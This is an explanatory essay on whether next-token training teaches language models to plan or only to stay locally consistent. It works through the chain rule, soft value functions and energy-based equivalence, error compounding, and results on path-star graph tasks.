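# Does next-token prediction teach language models to plan, or only to stay locally consistent?

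## What next-token training asks for and what counts as planning

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train one on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each piece fairly well from the pieces before it. GPT, Claude and Llama all began this way. Researchers disagree about what this training teaches. Some think a model learns only to make each step fit the last, with no plan for where the text is going. Others think it cannot predict the next word well without some grasp of the words after it. Much of the disagreement depends on the details of the training procedure.

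### How the training works

Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The word "unplanned" might become two tokens, "un" and "planned". The list typically has between 30,000 and 100,000 entries, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). Given some text, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

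The standard measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". An optimisation method called gradient descent makes small adjustments to the network's weights to lower the average loss over all positions.

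During training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, whatever it predicted earlier. This is called teacher forcing. If the model favours "the" after "So long and thanks for", where the real sentence has "all", the mistake adds to the loss, but the input for the next prediction is still "So long and thanks for all".

When someone uses the finished model, there is no true text to supply, so the model's own output takes its place. A program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the program appends "all" to the prompt, and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This loop is called autoregressive generation. The program can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), but more often it samples one at random, using the model's probabilities or an adjusted version of them.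 Greediness in this sense is a property of the rule for picking tokens, not of the model, although people often complain that language models are greedy by construction.

After the first stage of training, on ordinary text, developers train commercial systems on example instructions and answers, again with the cross-entropy loss. They then use human preferences or other rewards to make good whole answers more likely. The debate about planning is mainly about what the first stage can teach by itself.

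### The case against planning

The cross-entropy loss scores a model's prediction of each token given the true prefix, without specifying where the text should end up. A model can achieve most of the possible reduction in loss by continuing the text fluently. For example, the last few words are enough to guess "was" after "Yesterday, the weather". Tokens that reflect a decision about where the whole text is heading are rarer. In a 200-token story with one early choice among four openings, only one of which suits the ending, a model that gives the four equal probability has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, at that position. Averaged over the story, that adds 0.007 per token.

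Teacher forcing strengthens the sceptic's argument. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever made up the joke had the punchline before settling on shoes and spies. But a model trained with teacher forcing already has both "shoes" and "spies" in its input when it has to predict "sneakers", so it only needs to find the word that connects them. It can learn that connection without learning how to choose a promising pair. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore call next-token learning myopic, arguing that it fits the later tokens by local rules of coherence and memorises the earlier ones without a global plan.

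The argument extends an earlier one in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), where Bachmann and Nagarajan try to make precise a growing suspicion that a next-token predictor is merely an impressive "improv artist". In their example, a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. The novelist has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. A model trained with teacher forcing is given the conflict and backstory, so it can learn to deduce the resolution from them. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that, when writing its own stories, such a model would invent arbitrary conflicts and backstories and then force contrived resolutions on them. They admit that this is hard to test, but *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) repeats the diagnosis as a known limitation of the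 objective. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, add that the model must commit to one token at every step and cannot explore several continuations first. That seems to be a problem with generation more than with the loss, since the model's output is a distribution over all candidate tokens, and the program running it picks one.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs a company developing an alternative approach, is more skeptical. He argues that planning requires a world model, which takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. In an April 2026 lecture, which Brown University reported in *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of the current systems that act in the world can predict the outcomes of their actions. Discussing common sense and planning in the interview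 *AI for the Real World*, he said that language models are "just never going to get there." This claim is broader than the one about teacher forcing, and an argument about the pun does not establish it.

The sceptical claim worth testing is that a model makes the easy gains first in training, after which too little signal remains to teach it the rest. This claim accepts that the loss allows planning, since a model reaches the lowest possible loss only by getting every probability right, including those for "shoes" and "spies".

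### The case for planning

The opposing argument is that the right probability for the next token often depends on later tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example "Someone who handles financial records is", followed by "a" or "an". The correct article depends on a noun that has not yet appeared. Suppose the noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with 0.2. Then the right probability for "an" is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. A model that relied on the general frequency of the two articles might give "an" only 0.2. If the next token was "an", its loss would be 1.61, compared with 0.22 for a model that gave 0.8. Here the loss penalizes a failure to anticipate later tokens, even though it scores one token at a time.

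The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives a longer-range example from chess, where predicting a strong player's next move probably taksome reasoning about replies several moves ahead. The post also notes that in a transformer, the network design behind most language models, later positions can use the results of computations at earlier ones. The error on a later token therefore also adjusts the earlier computations, so training favours computation at one position that helps predict tokens well beyond the next one.

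Scott Alexander defends the same side with a more general argument in the essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person working out a sum is not thinking about either. By analogy, "next-token predictor" describes the pressure that shaped the network and leaves open what happens inside it. That seems right, and it answers anyone who infers from the name of the objective that models don't plan. But it gives no reason to think that the pressure produced planning. A model could also get the article right by having memorised that "financial records is" tends to come before "an", without representing "accountant" anywhere in its internal states.

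### Four questions that the debate runs together

Part of the trouble is that people cite evidence on one question as if it settled another.

A next-token predictor with enough capacity can represent a planned text. The probability of any text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so some set of next-token probabilities reproduces whatever a careful planner would write. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this and argue on other grounds.

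Researchers disagree mainly about how much data and which objective training needs to find such a predictor, and much less about whether it can find one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reported a clear negative result on an artificial path-finding task. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reported that autoregressive models reach perfect accuracy on tasks of this family, given sufficient data and an objective that enforces the structure of the problem. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that optimising the next-token loss can capture long-range structure.

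*Does the model use what it has learned when it generates?* A network may have information about a later word but not use it when writing the words before it. Small errors may also compound, because the model's own output becomes its input. The evidence differs between models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for a planned rhyme at the line break in small open models and did not find one. There are three possible explanations: the models are too small to plan, the method failed to detect a plan, or the models choose the rhyme only when they reach it.

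Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to anticipate the future without teaching it to prefer one future over another. A model that predicts a chess player's move may well compute a route to checkmate, but the wish to win is the player's. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls ordinary pretraining "consequence-blind" because the training text already exists and the model's outputs cannot change it. A reader's comment under the post gives a simple example. Suppose a model makes two predictions in a row, and in the data a first value of 0 is always followed by another 0, while a first value of 1 is followed by something hard to guess. A model that tried to make its second prediction easier would output 0 too often in its first. Training pushes against this because the loss compares the first prediction with the real data, and the model then receives the real first value whatever it predicted.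 The post adds that the argument weakens once the training text includes the output of language models. The argument also does not apply to the later training stages, where developers reward the model for how its own answers turn out.

### What would count as planning

Text is locally consistent when each step fits the steps just before it, whether or not the text as a whole reaches a goal. Global planning means choosing earlier steps because of a later outcome that they make possible. Planning is hard to detect from outside because it depends on why the steps were chosen. A model may reach a good ending by luck or from memory, and a bad ending does not rule out a plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a small model, Gemma-2-2B, that sometimes planned toward an incorrect answer.

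Finding information inside a model about words it has not yet written is not enough to show that it plans, as Hanna and Ameisen explain. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs only the last number and a rule to produce the next one, so it plans nothing. An observer with access to its internal states could still forecast many of its future tokens without error, because the last number and the rule determine them.

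Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two causal conditions for latent planning, which is planning that happens in a model's internal states without being written out. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word when the time comes (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for the later one (backward planning). In the accountant example, a representation of "accountant" meets the forward condition if it leads the model to write "accountant", and the backward condition if it also leads the model to write "an" instead of "a" beforehand.

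One can occur without the other. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model is planning forward if it forms a representation of Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas" and deleting that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later. But the word in between, "is", would have come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation very likely had no part in choosing it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses two similar criteria under different names: the model must encode the future token, and the encoding must influence the tokens that come before it. A model that writes acceptable text without meeting both criteria is improvising.

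### Policies and value functions

Two terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, make the contrast exact. On a small example map, one road leads from the start S to A and another leads from S to B. Roads from A lead to the goal G and to a dead end X. Roads from B lead to X and to another dead end, Y.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next step in each situation. One policy on this map goes from S to A with probability 0.3 and to B with probability 0.7. At A and at B, it gives each next step equal probability. An autoregressive language model is also a policy, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes. The situation is the text so far, and the step is the next token.

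A value function gives each situation a number for how well things will turn out from there, in this case the chance of reaching G. The natural way to compute it is backwards from the endings. G has value 1, while X and Y have value 0. A gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and B gets 0. The start, S, gets 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15. These values are for a traveller who follows the policy above. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* does the same kind of backward calculation for a traveller who always takes the best option, replacing the average at each step with a maximum. On this map, that would raise A and S to 1 and leave B at 0.

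A traveller who goes from S to B to X follows a real road at each step, so the journey is locally consistent. A traveller who turns toward A because B cannot lead to G has planned. The turn alone doesn't show planning, since the policy above also turns toward A three times in ten, regardless of G.

Suppose a language model is trained on written records of such journeys. If the records never mention a destination, its best prediction at S is 0.3 and 0.7, and looking ahead would not lower its loss at that step. If every record starts with the traveller's destination, and travellers bound for G always go through A, the correct probability for A after "G, S" is 1. The model could find this probability by working back from G, which amounts to computing a value function, or by remembering what usually follows "G, S". On a map this small, both methods would give the same loss.

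## What the mathematics of the training objective allows

The next-token loss scores one token at a time, yet a model that brings it to its lowest possible value gives the right probability to every whole text. The reason is the chain rule of probability. For a text made of the tokens y₁ to y_T,

P(y₁, …, y_T) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁),

where the bar stands for "given". The rule holds for any distribution over texts, even the output of an author who always writes the last line first. It also works in the other direction. To find the probability of a token after some prefix, add up the probabilities of all texts that begin with the prefix and that token, then divide by the total for all texts that begin with the prefix.

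Suppose that in a body of text "She works in finance. She is" continues with "an accountant" 30 percent of the time, "an auditor" 30 percent and "a banker" 40 percent. The correct next-token probability is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for "an" and 0.4 for "a". After "an", each of the two nouns has probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. After "a", "banker" is certain. Multiplying the probabilities of the two words in each phrase gives the original figures: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for each "an" phrase and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "a banker".

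Losses add up in the same way. If the text has "an accountant", a perfect model has a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 at "an" and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 at "accountant". The sum is 1.20, which is −ln 0.3, the loss for the phrase as a unit. Cao and Vempala state the general result that the next-token losses over a document sum to the negative logarithm of the document's probability. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that autoregressive training is exact maximum likelihood, which means the loss is lowest for the model under which the training documents, taken whole, are most probable. A model that pairs openings with the wrong endings gives real documents less probability than it should, so its loss is higher.

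So the correct probability of "an" is a sum over futures, although a model could also have memorised it without performing the sum.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest text

A program that samples from the correct probabilities writes the three phrases as often as they occur in the source. Greedy decoding always starts with "an", because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and must then complete a phrase of probability 0.3. It can no longer produce "a banker", which is the most likely phrase at 0.4. This happens even though the model's probabilities are all correct, because the decoding rule chooses the first word by the combined probability of all its continuations, when the aim was to find the single most likely phrase.

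Sampling at a low temperature, a common compromise between greedy decoding and plain sampling, has a similar flaw. It raises each next-token probability to some power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 3, the probability of "an" rises from 0.6 to 0.77. Raising the probabilities of whole phrases to the third power instead gives 0.027, 0.027 and 0.064, and after rescaling "a" is more likely, at 0.54. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that these two ways of sharpening a distribution differ in general. Compared with sharpening token by token, sharpening whole texts favours tokens with a few likely continuations over tokens with many unlikely ones. They describe the whole-text version as having an "implicit bias towards planning".

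Doing this exactly would require a sum over all possible completions at every step, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out. Karan and Du approximate it. Their program generates a stretch of text, picks a random position and regenerates everything from there on. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, with odds that depend on how probable each is as a whole. They tested this on three small open models without training them further. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and outperformed it on HumanEval, a programming test.

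Karan and Du's experiments bear on whether models use what they have learned when they generate text. The models they tested already favored good solutions more than ordinary sampling showed, so some of the apparent lack of foresight came from the sampling. The result is weaker evidence that the models plan internally, because the sampler compares passages the model has already written.

### When the right probability is hard to compute

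The chain rule guarantees that correct next-token probabilities exist, but not that a network can compute them in a reasonable time. Cao and Vempala give the example of documents of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where m is a very large number. An author can produce these easily by choosing two random primes, multiplying them, and writing the product first. A left-to-right model has to begin with m and then find its factors. If factoring such numbers is hard, as cryptographers commonly assume, no efficient autoregressive model can come close to the true distribution once the numbers are long enough.

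The difficulty comes from the order of the text. If the documents read "p₁ × p₂ = m", the model would only have to generate two primes and multiply them. Bachmann and Nagarajan's novelist, who settles the backstory before writing the conflict, is like the author who picks the primes first. Inferring a novelist's hidden choice from the text so far is presumably much easier than factoring, and a model can also make its own choice. But the factoring example shows that a next-token predictor may face a harder problem than the writer did.

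Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove a related result about finding the likeliest text. They start from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and build a model that works as follows:

- It writes m random bits, which stand for one assignment of true and false to the variables.
- If the assignment makes the formula true, the model stops. The text then has probability 1/2^m.
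- If not, the model adds one of two filler tokens, each with probability ½, and then stops. These texts have probability 1/2^(m+1), half as much.

Every next-token probability in this model is easy to compute, but finding the model's most likely text would also reveal whether any assignment makes the formula true. That problem is called SAT, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Calculating the probability that the text ends right after the m bits is even harder, because it amounts to counting all the assignments that make the formula true.

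That chance is a value function, with the early ending as the goal. So even if a model's next-token probabilities are perfect, there may be no efficient way to compute from them how likely a particular ending is. Pachet and Roy connect this with a familiar error, in which language models miss a requested line length by one syllable. The connection is plausible, but the theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models. A model trained on a lot of metrical verse may have learned to count syllables well enough without solving the general problem.

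### Compounding errors

A popular objection to autoregressive generation, which Yann LeCun has done much to spread, is that small errors accumulate. In the version that Bachmann and Nagarajan set out, a prompt has a unique correct answer of T tokens. Given the correct text so far, the model gets each token wrong with probability ε. The chance of a completely correct answer is then

(1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 200, the probability of no errors is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step therefore makes at least one error with probability about 0.87.

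The algebra is the chain rule again, with 1 − ε for every factor, but people disagree about the assumptions. Most prompts have many acceptable answers, and a model that writes "an auditor" where the source had "an accountant" has usually not made an error. The error rate also varies between tokens. A proof has a few hard decisions, and much of the text between them is routine. Miranda (2026) adds in a draft essay, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, that the argument assumes errors are unrecoverable. The formula fails if a model corrects its mistakes, or if a program checks the output and tries again.

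Retrying can raise the chance of an error-free 200-token output from 0.13 to about 0.94 without any change to the model. If the output is split into ten steps of 20 tokens, each step is free of errors with probability 0.99²⁰, about 0.82. With a perfect checker and up to three independent attempts at each step, the chance that a step succeeds rises to 0.994, and the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.94. This is a best case, because real checkers are imperfect and a model often repeats its mistakes.

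Bachmann and Nagarajan reply, more fundamentally, that the argument assumes the model predicts the next token with 99 percent accuracy whenever the text so far is correct. On a task that requires a plan, such a model has already learned the plan at nearly every step. Compounding errors are therefore failures to carry out the plan, and they do not establish what training has taught the model. Their own concern is that training may fail to produce an accurate predictor, in which case no checker could recover a plan from the model.

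Miranda suggests that leading developers have dealt with the problem by reducing the per-token error rate, ε, until models can work for about as long as users need. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the chance of 200 flawless tokens from 0.13 to 0.82. Miranda's evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 people had to supervise nearly every step a model took, and by 2026 long sequences of unsupervised steps were routine, with no change in the basic kind of architecture. That fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit if models had become better at recovering from errors.

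### Whole-text scores and token scores

LeCun is also a longtime advocate of energy-based models, which assign one score to a complete output. They seem a natural alternative for planning because every part of a text can affect the score, and the model does not fix the first word before evaluating the last. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes autoregressive models as giving up this global score. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025, revised May 2026) shows how to recover it.

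One way to define probabilities over responses is to give each complete response to a prompt a score R, with higher scores for better responses. The probability of a response is then the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, that sum has about 10⁸⁹⁵ terms, which is why hardly anyone trains language models this way.

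An autoregressive model has a score q(s, y) for each candidate next token y, where s is the text so far. These scores are usually called logits. The sum needed to turn them into probabilities runs only over the vocabulary, and Blondel and colleagues write its logarithm as

V(s) = ln Σ exp q(s, y).

The probability of y is then exp(q(s, y) − V(s)), where V is the soft value function. It is "soft" because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials behaves like a smoothed maximum. If one score is far above the others, V is close to that score, and if several scores are close together, V is somewhat higher than any of them.

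Now let r(s, y) be the part of the whole-text score R that belongs to token y. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two models give every text the same probability if

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y).

When y ends the text, there is no future value to add, so q(s, y) equals r(s, y). If R does not divide naturally among the tokens, all of it can go on the last one. Each token's score depends on the value of the state it leads to, so the calculation has to start at the ends of texts and work back. Reinforcement learning researchers call the equation a soft Bellman equation, and it is related to the backward calculation on the map with destination G.

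In the finance example, let R be the logarithm of each phrase's probability and treat the noun as the end of the text. "An accountant" and "an auditor" each score ln 0.3 = −1.20, and "a banker" scores ln 0.4 = −0.92. Working back:

| State | Soft value | With an ordinary maximum |
|---|---|---|
| after "an" | ln(0.3 + 0.3) = −0.51 | −1.20 |
| after "a" | ln 0.4 = −0.92 | −0.92 |
| before either | ln(0.6 + 0.4) = 0 | −0.92 |

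The token score of "an" is the soft value of the state after it, −0.51, so its probability is exp(−0.51 − 0) = 0.6, as before. The last column is for a planner that looks only for the single likeliest phrase, and so starts with "a". Greedy decoding fails here because it picks the token with the higher soft value, and two moderately likely phrases together give "an" a higher soft value than one likelier phrase gives "a".

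Converting token scores into the score of a given text takes little computation, but converting whole-text scores into token scores requires working through every possible text. Blondel and colleagues argue that training does this second conversion implicitly. They prove that the lowest possible next-token loss, under teacher forcing, equals the lowest possible loss for a model that scores whole texts, and that the recursion turns a best model of one kind into a best model of the other. They conclude that when next-token training fails to teach planning, the cause is the difficulty of reaching the objective's minimum, not the objective itself.

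This rebuts Bachmann and Nagarajan less than it may appear to, because they question whether training finds a perfect next-token predictor. Blondel and colleagues prove properties of such a predictor, and they state that their result holds in "function space", where a model is a huge table with a separate adjustable entry for every context and next token. A real network has to produce all these entries from a much smaller set of shared weights.

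They also give a bound for imperfect models. Let q* be the exact token scores and q the scores of the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over texts, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical, is at most

2T · max |q* − q|,

where T is the maximum length and the maximum runs over every context and token. For T = 200 and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 4. That would be a big difference: on average, texts from one distribution could be about 55 times likelier there than under the other. For small errors, however, the bound is very loose. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives T · max |q* − q|² / 2, which is 0.01 in this case. Either way the error grows in proportion to length, provided that the token scores are accurate in every context, including very rare ones. For a network that has to compress a future-looking calculation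 into its weights, that is a demanding condition.

Blondel and colleagues tested the theory on two artificial languages small enough to list every possible text. One had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and texts 4 tokens long, giving 4,096 texts. The other had a vocabulary of 4 tokens and texts 8 tokens long, giving 65,536. They trained pairs of small transformers with 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. One model in each pair was autoregressive, predicting each token from the tokens before it, and the other read the whole text and gave it a single score. Both approached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. After they converted the whole-text model's scores with the recursion, the results also matched the autoregressive model's token scores.

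The match was worse when the data put nearly all the probability on one text. The two distributions still converged, but the scores did not. This is unsurprising, since a token's probability stays near 1 whether its score is 20 or 30 above the rest.

The experiment confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about learning to plan. The researchers calculated the exact loss over every possible text, so neither model had to generalise from a sample. Real training sets contain a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a planner is useful mainly on texts outside them.

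Blondel and colleagues note that the equivalence ignores optimisation error, when training does not find the best weights, and approximation error, when no setting of the weights is good enough. They also point out that an autoregressive network must represent the local score r and use only the text so far to estimate the value of all possible continuations, whereas a whole-text model only has to score the complete text. They leave open whether R is much easier to learn than q.

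### What the soft value measures

A language model's probabilities do not determine V, so they don't establish that every language model contains a value function. The summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* for general readers comes close to making that claim when it describes a perfect next-word predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance." This is a fair description of the output, but it is harder to support as a claim about a quantity inside the model.

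Adding a constant c(s) to all the token scores in a state s multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change, but the soft value V(s) rises by c(s). In the finance example, adding 5 to the scores of both nouns after "an" leaves each at probability 0.5 and raises the soft value of that state from −0.51 to 4.49. If the score of "an" stays at −0.51, the recursion now gives "an" a local score of −0.51 − 4.49 = −5. That is 5 lower than before, which offsets the 5 added to each noun, so the total for "an accountant" is still −1.20. Blondel and colleagues therefore subtract the average from each set of scores before comparing two models.

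One choice of constants makes it especially hard to interpret V as foresight. If every token score is the logarithm of the token's probability, the exponentials in each state sum to 1 and V is zero everywhere. The score is then entirely local, and the future contributes nothing to the recursion. Yet this model produces the same texts with the same probabilities as the one in the table, where the preference for one token over another came entirely from V.

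Some quantities stay the same when the constants change. The difference between the scores of "an" and "a" is always ln 0.6 − ln 0.4, and the total score of a text is fixed up to a constant for each prompt. The probabilities don't determine how much of a token's score is immediate and how much is an estimate of the future. To find out whether a model represents the future, researchers have to look at its internal states.

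When the last token carries all the score and R is the log-probability of the text, V(s) is the logarithm of how often the data pass through s. On the map, 30% of the journeys from S go to A and 70% go to B, so A has a soft value of ln 0.3 = −1.20 and B has ln 0.7 = −0.36. B therefore has the higher value, even though no road from B leads to G.

The training objective directs lookahead toward the continuations in the data. To direct the recursion toward a particular outcome, someone has to encode that outcome in R. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model does this by adding a reward to the original model's log-probability.

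### A guarantee for the next k tokens

Cao and Vempala's theorem addresses the sceptics' concerns more directly, because it applies to networks of limited size that have not reached zero error. They ask whether a small program, which they call a distinguisher, could tell the model's text from real text by examining k tokens at a time. The distinguisher receives a prefix from a real document and the next k tokens, which are either the real continuation or the model's own, and outputs 0 or 1. It might output 1 whenever a step in an algebraic derivation is invalid. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over positions in the document.

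The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text in order and carry information forward in a working memory. It assumes a fixed window k, a tolerance ε, and limits on the distinguisher's size and running time. Cao and Vempala prove that if a developer trains at only two model sizes and fully minimises the next-token loss at each, then with probability at least 0.9 the developer obtains a model that no distinguisher within those limits can tell from the data with an advantage above ε. The model's size grows polynomially in k, 1/ε and the distinguisher's size, and does not depend on the length of the documents.

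Cao and Vempala prove that a distinguisher with advantage α can be used to improve the model. The correction lowers the probability of the continuations that the distinguisher flags in the model's distribution over the next k tokens, then rescales. This reduces the next-token loss by at least α²/4k per token, and a slightly larger network can carry it out. So if a slightly larger network cannot reduce the loss by that much, no such distinguisher exists. The loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so a drop this large is possible at only a limited number of network sizes. A size picked at random from a long enough range will probably not be one of them. The developer doesn't need to know what the distinguisher is.

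For the debate about planning, this result is more useful than the chain rule because the model generates all k tokens itself, without teacher forcing within the window. If an early choice spoils the text 50 tokens later, and a small program could detect this, the next-token loss can still be reduced. This answers the strong form of the sceptic's case, that a loss on single tokens cannot reflect a failure of long-range structure.

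The guaranteed improvement is small, however. For a window of 200 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, it is 0.01/800, or 0.0000125 per token. The sceptic claims that too little signal remains after the easy gains, and Cao and Vempala prove only that some remains. They also do not show that gradient descent would find it, because their theorem assumes a network that already has the lowest loss possible for its size.

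The improved network in the proof is also slow to run. It looks ahead by enumerating every possible sequence of k tokens, weighting each by its probability and the distinguisher's output, and adding up the results to get the next-token probabilities. With two tokens in the alphabet and k = 20, that is about a million sequences. The bound on running time is therefore exponential in k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some data. They again use factoring as the example, because a small program can check a factorisation quickly even though finding one seems to take very long. For more regular text, they expect that shortcuts exist.

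The guarantee also applies only to windows that start from a real prefix, so it does not cover the 200 tokens that follow 5,000 tokens of the model's own writing unless k is large enough to include all 5,200, which takes correspondingly more resources. It does not cover transformers either, though the result gives no reason to think they would do worse.

Finally, the theorem averages the loss over the true distribution of documents, while developers have only a finite sample. Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents a model needs before minimising the loss on the sample has the same effect. On Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, the models fitted their training examples but failed on new graphs of the same kind.

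## Small tasks where next-token training fails to look ahead

A network may be able to represent a low-loss solution that training never finds. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task to show this in as simple a setting as they could. The graph, which they call a path-star, has several arms of equal length running outward from a centre node. The numbers on the nodes are arbitrary labels. This example has three arms, each with four nodes counting the centre:

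```
       7 → 31 → 5
     ↗
  12 → 40 → 9 → 22   (goal)
     ↘
       18 → 3 → 26
```

The model has to write the path from the centre, 12, to a named goal, here 22. It doesn't get the picture. It gets the edges in random order, each with the node nearer the centre first, followed by the centre and the goal:

```
9 22 | 12 18 | 31 5 | 12 40 | 3 26 | 7 31 | 40 9 | 12 7 | 18 3 / 12 22 = 12 40 9 22
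```

The answer is everything after the equals sign. The loss covers only the answer, because the graph is random and no model could predict it.

A person could solve this by trying each arm, but it is easier to trace the path back from the goal, because every node except the centre has exactly one edge leading into it. Here, 9 comes before 22, 40 before 9, and 12 before 40. Writing these in reverse gives the answer. A left-to-right model has all the information it needs, including the goal, but it must work out 9 before it can know to write 40.

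### How a shortcut uses up the signal

In teacher-forced training, the model predicts 9 with "12 40" already in its input. It only has to find the edge that starts with 40 and copy the other node. Once 9 is in the input, it can find 22 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The horse got the answers wrong when the trainer was absent.

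Transformers learn this kind of copying easily, so the loss on the later nodes soon falls almost to zero, and only the node after the centre still influences the weights. This removes useful information from training, because the later nodes are the steps of the backward trace. A model that had to predict 9 from the prompt alone would learn a single lookup from the goal, and could build on it to find 40.

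Three edges start at 12, so the shortcut doesn't help the model find 40. That takes two lookups in a row, and the loss improves only when both are right. A model that gets the first lookup right and the second wrong ends up at an unrelated node and does no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the node after the centre the "indecipherable token".

They also state the difficulty as a proposition. Suppose a task requires a chain of l subroutines, each chosen from a set C of candidates, and changing any one of them completely changes the first tokens of the answer. If the learner gets feedback only on those first tokens, it needs time that grows at least as fast as |C|^l. With ten candidates, there are 100,000 possible chains of five subroutines and 10²⁰ possible chains of 20.

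The bound does not apply if earlier training already favours the right subroutines, if the path is very short, or if the graphs are so small relative to the training set that the model can memorise them. It also fails for a learner that tends to use the same subroutine at every step, because it has only ten options to try, however long the path. In the path-star task, the right solution does use the same subroutine at every step. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this, and they describe their case as conceptual and empirical, without a formal proof. The proposition gives a reason why the task could be hard, but experiments are needed to show that it is.

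On a new graph with five arms, a model that spreads its guess evenly among them has a loss of ln 5, about 1.61, at the node after the centre. Averaged over a five-token answer, that is 0.32 per token, compared with 0.007 for the 200-token story with one early choice among four openings. Plenty of signal therefore remains here after the easy gains, contrary to the sceptical claim, but small changes to the weights do little to reduce the loss.

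### What the models learned

For each graph shape, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training graphs, with labels from 0 to 99. The test graphs had the same shape and differed only in their labels and the order of their edges, so a failure could not be due to unfamiliar sizes. They trained a small transformer from scratch, fine-tuned the pretrained 36-layer model GPT-2 Large, and trained Mamba, a network that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back over all of it. They trained each model until it fitted the training data, and gave the models that needed less compute up to 500 passes in case they learned the general solution late.

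These are the results for GPT-2 Large, as percentages. Arm lengths count the centre.

| Graph | Chance | Correct path | Follows a randomly chosen arm | Trained on first choice only | Trained on reversed path | Trained with prefix hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms of 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
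| 10 arms of 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the model chose an arm at random. Mamba did the same, scoring 48.5% with two arms of five nodes and 20.2% with five arms, so the failure is not limited to transformers.

To confirm that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave each one a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the start of its answer. In the example, a model that starts with "12 18" would continue with 3 and 26, even though the prompt names 22 as the goal. The models followed the arm they were put on between 96% and 100% of the time on every shape except the one with 20 arms, where they had trouble fitting even the training data. (The 0.0 in that row is hard to square with the 3.5% of whole paths that the same model got right.)

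Given the correct first choice, the small transformer stayed almost perfectly accurate on arms of up to 40 nodes, so compounding errors were not the problem. A program that retried until the path ended at the goal would succeed on a five-arm graph in about five attempts, but the program would then be doing the looking ahead. For a task with ten such choices in a row and a check only at the end, random guessing would take almost ten million attempts on average.

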